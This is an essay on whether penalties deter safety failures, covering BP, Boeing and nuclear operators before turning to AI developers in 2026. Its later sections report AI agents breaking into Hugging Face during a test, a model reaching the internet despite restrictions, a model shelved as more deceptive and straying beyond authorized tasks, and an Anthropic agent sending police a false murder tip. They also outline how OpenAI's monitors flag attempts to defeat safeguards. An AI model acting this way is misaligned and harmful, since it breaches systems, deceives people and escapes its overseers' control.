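In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 170. All 15 died in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from a drum that released flammable liquid and vapor. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, blamed cost-cutting by BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. According to CBS News, the board found that BP had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries soon after the two companies merged.

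OSHA fined BP $21 million, a record at the time. BP set aside $1.6 billion for victims' claims, according to the NZ Herald, which was about 76 times the fine. BP also promised OSHA that it would correct the refinery's hazards by September 2009. When inspectors returned that year, they found improvements but issued 270 notices for hazards BP had failed to correct and cited 439 new willful violations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. OSHA proposed penalties of $87.4 million. After 29 of the notices were found to be duplicates (OSHA, 2010), BP paid $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards. It settled most of the new violations in 2012 for $13 million.

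That works out to $210,000 for each uncorrected hazard. OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* reports that BP allocated $500 million to bring the refinery's safety up to date. At a discount rate of 10% a year, postponing $500 million of work for one year saves a company about $45 million, nearly as much as the penalty. The penalty therefore gave BP little financial reason to hurry, though this doesn't prove that BP delayed on purpose.

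In April 2010, less than six months after OSHA proposed its record penalty, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion. In 2016 a court approved a further settlement of $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states, including a civil penalty of $5.5 billion. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion.

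These sums were far larger than anything BP could have saved. A presidential commission found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had also saved time, and the rig cost roughly $1 million a day. A shortcut that saved ten days, or $10 million, would have been worth risking a $65 billion loss only if it raised the chance of a blowout by less than 1 in 6,500. BP may have expected to pay much less, because federal law capped damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, apart from cleanup, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. But cleanup alone could run to billions. The people making the decisions either badly underestimated the danger or had more to gain from finishing the well than from protecting BP's shareholders.

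The penalties for Texas City were also poorly suited to preventing the next disaster, because OSHA's agreement covered a refinery, while a different part of the company drilled wells under a different regulator. After the spill, BP replaced its chief executive and created a central safety division that could intervene in operations. The government meanwhile suspended deepwater drilling, reorganized the regulator and tightened the rules, so nobody can say how much of BP's later conduct was due to the $65 billion. Fatal accidents at BP's refineries also did not end. The Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) links Texas City to a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

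### Boeing's two agreements

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to its new 737 MAX after a few hours of training on a computer, without expensive simulator sessions. The plane's MCAS software could push its nose down. Boeing first told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS would operate only in a rare high-speed maneuver, then extended it to nearly the plane's whole range of speeds. Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the change in 2016 and hid it from the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

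Prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud but put the case on hold for three years under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). After deciding that Boeing had broken that agreement, they replaced it with the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

| What Boeing had to pay or spend | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
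| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Compensation to victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Minimum spending on safety, quality and compliance | None | $455 million |

The first fine equaled Boeing's own estimate of what simulator training would cost it (F = b in the notation of deterrence theory), so the fine alone could deter only a company that was certain to be caught. The two fines together came to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, and would deter only if the chance of paying them was above one half. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) puts the cost of the crashes to Boeing at more than $20 billion. At that cost, the deception made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 1.2 percentage points.

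The 2021 agreement came with reforms at Boeing, which set up a safety committee on its board and made all its engineers report through the chief engineer instead of the business units. Prosecutors decided against an outside monitor, partly because they believed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not assisted it. In a separate case about Boeing's production, the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) set a civil penalty of $27.2 million and deferred part of it while Boeing improved its controls.

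On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years were due to end, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair without recording it, so nobody inspected it afterwards, and four bolts were missing, according to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) from the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. The NTSB also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a known problem with its records.

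Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 warned that doing assembly steps out of order could produce unsafe planes. In the Justice Department's view, senior executives prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing this practice. Boeing had concentrated on how its staff communicated with regulators, the failure that led to the charge, and had not done enough about the factory. A fine for one AI incident could have a similarly narrow effect. A developer might secure its test systems after a break-in but still neglect its tests for biological weapons risks.

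Prosecutors declared in May 2024 that Boeing had breached its earlier agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. The 2025 agreement required no plea. The judge allowed prosecutors to drop the charge, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. The case ended in June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash.

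The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025), much as the Gujarat factories hired their own auditors. The deal is unusual because it directly requires safety spending, a total of $455 million. But that total includes money Boeing had spent since July 2024, some of which it might have spent anyway.

Malay Mail (2025) reported that Boeing has since expanded training and cut back on out-of-order work. The fines don't fully explain these changes. After the door accident, the FAA increased its oversight and stopped Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 planes a month. The limit removed much of the reward for rushing and took effect long before the second fine.

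### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the operator of Three Mile Island $155,000 for the 1979 accident. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut for more than six years.

Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they feared that another accident would turn the public against them all. The institute graded each plant and showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, who did not want to be seen at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer for property damage also began to consider the grades when setting premiums. In 1987, regulators shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant because control-room staff were sleeping on duty. The company's chief executive lost his job after the institute went to his board. The fine was $1.25 million, but the plant stayed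 closed for two years.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s, though the government was also tightening its rules and stationing inspectors at plants. Peer pressure didn't always work. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The company had persuaded regulators to let it postpone an inspection, and it later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading them.

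Most American nuclear operators at the time were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. AI developers have the same reason to fear a rival's disaster, but they compete for customers and staff, and a lab that lets its competitors inspect it may reveal what makes its models better.

### Who inside the company pays

The 2021 agreement barred Boeing from taking a tax deduction for its fine or having anyone reimburse it, so the cost fell on shareholders. Some had bought their shares after the deception, while some earlier shareholders had sold in time to profit from it. Investors sued the directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, but according to HeraldNet no director had to pay anything.

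Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during the 737 MAX crashes, paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors, and the company paid $200 million (SEC, 2022). Boeing had fired him in 2019, but he left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. Prosecutors put one of the technical pilots on trial, and a jury acquitted him. After Deepwater Horizon, prosecutors charged two rig supervisors with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and no one went to prison for the blowout.

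Staff may fear their own bosses more than the law, and that fear can promote safety or undermine it, depending on what the company punishes. One of Boeing's technical pilots wrote in 2014 that if regulators demanded costlier training, the blame "will be thrown squarely on my shoulders". He expected trouble at work for costing Boeing money, and a crash must have seemed remote. Some of the environmental managers in Thornton and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, worried more about losing their jobs over a violation than about the legal penalties.

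An AI executive who owns 1% of a developer effectively bears $8 million of an $800 million fine and gains $2 million from a $200 million saving, so her interests are close to the company's. Managers paid for this year's results have no such stake in the fine. The developer could give them one by holding back part of their bonuses for several years and canceling it for anyone found to have skipped a safeguard. A legislature could require this and forbid insurers from making up the loss. To keep managers from hiding breaches, the rule would need to let those who report problems early keep at least part of the bonus.

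## How AI developers and insurers have responded so far

OpenAI slowed its research in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. No fine had prompted the slowdown. According to OpenAI's account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and then reviewed the other jobs one by one.

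On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. On August 18 it cited this conclusion among its reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Many other Astra jobs had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

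After a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the August measures, OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short, but even a month's delay can put a developer at a disadvantage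 against its competitors.

### Twenty percent of what

OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. These detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which check for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. For Astra, it covers any use with tools.

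OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is much less than 20% of all its compute. If the monitored work made up 30% of the company's total compute, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total. The overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

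A developer that spent $1 billion a year on the monitored inference would pay about $200 million a year for this system, as much as the safeguard in the running example costs. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to explain spending on that scale. But the 20% figure is OpenAI's own estimate. Monitoring that catches data theft also protects the company's secrets, so it would have bought some of this protection even if it had no concern for outsiders.

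### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's stated reason was that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work, as quoted by SmarterX, an AI education firm. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution, and companies seldom announce that they are acting on their lawyers' advice.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Even before that, OpenAI must have known that someone might sue. Under negligence law, the company would find it much harder to defend itself over a second break-in if it had changed nothing after the first.

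OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that liability was not the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to an Axios report that Constantin cites, yet OpenAI gave it the strictest controls because of what it might be able to do. A company concerned only with past harm would have had less reason to do this, but fear of liability for future harm could have led to the same decision.

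OpenAI's staff were another source of pressure. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed the statement calling for a slower pace, according to SmarterX. Replacing them would be expensive, and some could go to a rival. Investors may have pushed for either speed or caution. Mills reports that OpenAI is preparing to go public, which adds to the pressure for better models, but another break-in could scare off buyers of its shares.

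Anthropic is a rough comparison. It is subject to the same California law but said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin. The two companies faced the same fines but behaved differently, so something other than the fines probably explains the difference, such as the break-in or the Astra results. Two companies are too few to tell which.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has at least affected what developers publish. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI released a document that, according to OpenAI (2026), explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements" in California and the European Union. But OpenAI still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may define catastrophic risk differently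 and does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds.

This suggests that the law changed OpenAI's paperwork more than its practices. Keeping two documents might also limit the company's liability, because SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI could put its firmest promises in that framework and its more ambitious aims in the other document, where changing them carries less legal risk, though a court might not accept the distinction.

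The law's influence on companies is also difficult to separate from their influence on the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the emerging agreement on safety frameworks a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". If a legislature requires what leading developers already do, compliance will be high even if the law has changed little.

Checking whether developers keep their promises is harder than checking whether they publish them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected before the law took effect that it contained no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues, in a Carnegie Endowment study of November 2026, are more favorable. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions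 while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. But they also say California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

According to the study, California still has to settle some basic questions, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Until the state decides how detailed frameworks must be, it will have trouble fining a developer for a vague one. The study also presents SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence for later policies. By that standard, the law could succeed without any fines, provided that developers report honestly.

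Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 15, 2026, may be a better test of penalties than SB 53. It alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit came after both of OpenAI's pauses, so it cannot have caused them, though the investigation that led to it may have contributed. The case is only weeks old, and its cost to the company won't be known for some time.

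### Lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits have had a more visible effect on Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with chatbots modeled on celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that its chatbots had given children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, according to a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

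Character.AI later added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced plans to bar anyone under 18 from open-ended conversations and let them create only one-time stories or videos. The restriction was a bigger concession than a warning label, because the app was popular with children and conversation was its main attraction.

The ban came a year after Garcia's lawsuit. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, attributes the decision to both lawsuits and regulatory pressure. By then, Texas had opened an investigation into whether the company misled children, US senators had asked about its safety practices, and California had just enacted a law on companion chatbots. The lawsuits may have drawn the regulators' attention, so the two may not be separate causes. The ban's effect on children's safety depends on how well the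 company could detect their ages.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Another suit concerns a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for Raine's death and says it is working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's protections. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued.

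A company can also lower its expected damages by making lawsuits harder to win. One mother who sued Character.AI told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company threatened years of appeals unless her family accepted arbitration, then refused to take part in the arbitration. She said it also made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his care team's advice. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the company was working to reduce p, the chance that victims win, while also making the product safer.

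In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were also likely to settle, according to Calvert (2026) in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. The terms are confidential, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, so other chatbot companies learned that such claims can force a settlement but not how much it costs. For this reason, confidential settlements may deter less than public fines.

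Character.AI has faced more lawsuits since the settlements became public. Kentucky filed a complaint the next day, January 8, alleging that the app encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual content (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). According to the law firm Wisner Baum, Pennsylvania sued in May because a chatbot named "Emilie" had posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake license number. In August, another firm, Gibbs Mura (2026), announced a further suit over harm to young users.

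### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company's accounts suggest that it would have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits against it.

| Character.AI's finances | Amount |
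|---|---|
| Compute, monthly in 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Compute, monthly in 2025 | $10 million |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total, or about $7 million a month |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total, or about $2.5 million a month |
| Revenue in its best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Monthly loss as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

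These figures come from the chief executive's declaration to the court, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed. Even if every month of 2026 had matched the company's best, compute and pay alone would have left it losing about $4.2 million a month before legal costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that its business was unsustainable even without them.

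The timing fits this explanation. Character.AI was already looking for a buyer or new funding in 2025, when it faced only two lawsuits over harm to children, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It had also stopped developing its own models and relied on models other companies had released.

Liability may still have mattered through its effect on investors. Many AI companies lose money for years and survive on outside funding. An investor considering Character.AI in 2026 would have had to expect to pay for lawsuits of unknown size as well as compute. The ban on open-ended chats with minors may also have reduced revenue. The documents don't show whether investors would have rescued the company if nobody had sued it.

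Character.AI is therefore a weak example of damages bankrupting a developer, but it may prove unable to pay its victims. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, so a court that relied on that valuation would have greatly overestimated what the company could pay three years later.

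In early December Character.ai chose two winning bids, one of over $32 million for its app, brand and models and one of $20 million from Disney for a license to some of its technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the first bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

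In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. This generally means that people with claims against the old company must seek payment from what it leaves behind and cannot pursue the buyer. To use invented figures, if $25 million remained after secured lenders and lawyers were paid, and the remaining claims, including those of injured users, totaled $200 million, each claimant would receive 12.5 cents on the dollar. Victims with claims against Google may do better because Google can pay. Patients of the jaw implant maker Vitek similarly turned to DuPont when Vitek went bankrupt.

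Character.AI gave up open-ended chats with minors, even though a company with so little to lose should have had a weak incentive to take care. It may have done so because it hoped to sell itself, and a buyer would pay less for an app that kept generating lawsuits. Regulators also had leverage that did not depend on the company's assets. Dozens of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18.

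### What insurers will cover

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they might have to pay. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose policy includes one of these clauses has to pay for that harm itself or find separate cover.

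Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a disaster. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Trout heard from insurers that such cover costs 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, which would be $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy.

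A policy of this size gives an insurer even less reason to demand expensive precautions than the $2 billion policy Trout proposes. If the developer in the running example skipped its safeguard, the insurer's expected loss would rise by only $3.75 million.

According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims. A developer that insures itself has no outside insurer to inspect it, but it also bears its own losses. Insurers' refusal to offer more cover may therefore give a company rich enough to pay claims a stronger incentive to be careful, but it does not help the victims of a company that has already run out of money.

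### Promises to the White House

Developers may worry more about losing permission to release a model than about fines. Kahn reports that the Trump administration has presented most of its requests to AI companies as voluntary but strongly implied that it would restrict releases by companies that refused. By Gan's figures, a month's lead could be worth about $1.7 billion, or 1,700 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

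In October 2026 the White House went further and ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of "rogue AI" immediately and help repair the damage. Anthropic had prompted the order by revealing that one of its research agents had tried to fill out visa applications and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither attempt got far, and Anthropic apparently discovered them months later, while searching its agents' logs. Because the order covers only known incidents, it does not reward companies for searching carefully, and those that search less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

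The most specific commitments are in the White House Accord of September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

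Mills reports doubts about some safety evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. She also notes that AI models now reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that companies deploy thousands of agents at once. Both make it harder for the auditors to review what the models do.

If the six companies become safer in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the accord was the reason. They all have the same deadline, so nobody can compare companies that hired auditors with similar ones that did not, and OpenAI had already tightened its controls before it signed. The audits could still help measure safety spending, which outsiders now know mainly from what companies choose to publish, but only if the standards due in January require each company to report that spending in a common form that an auditor can check.
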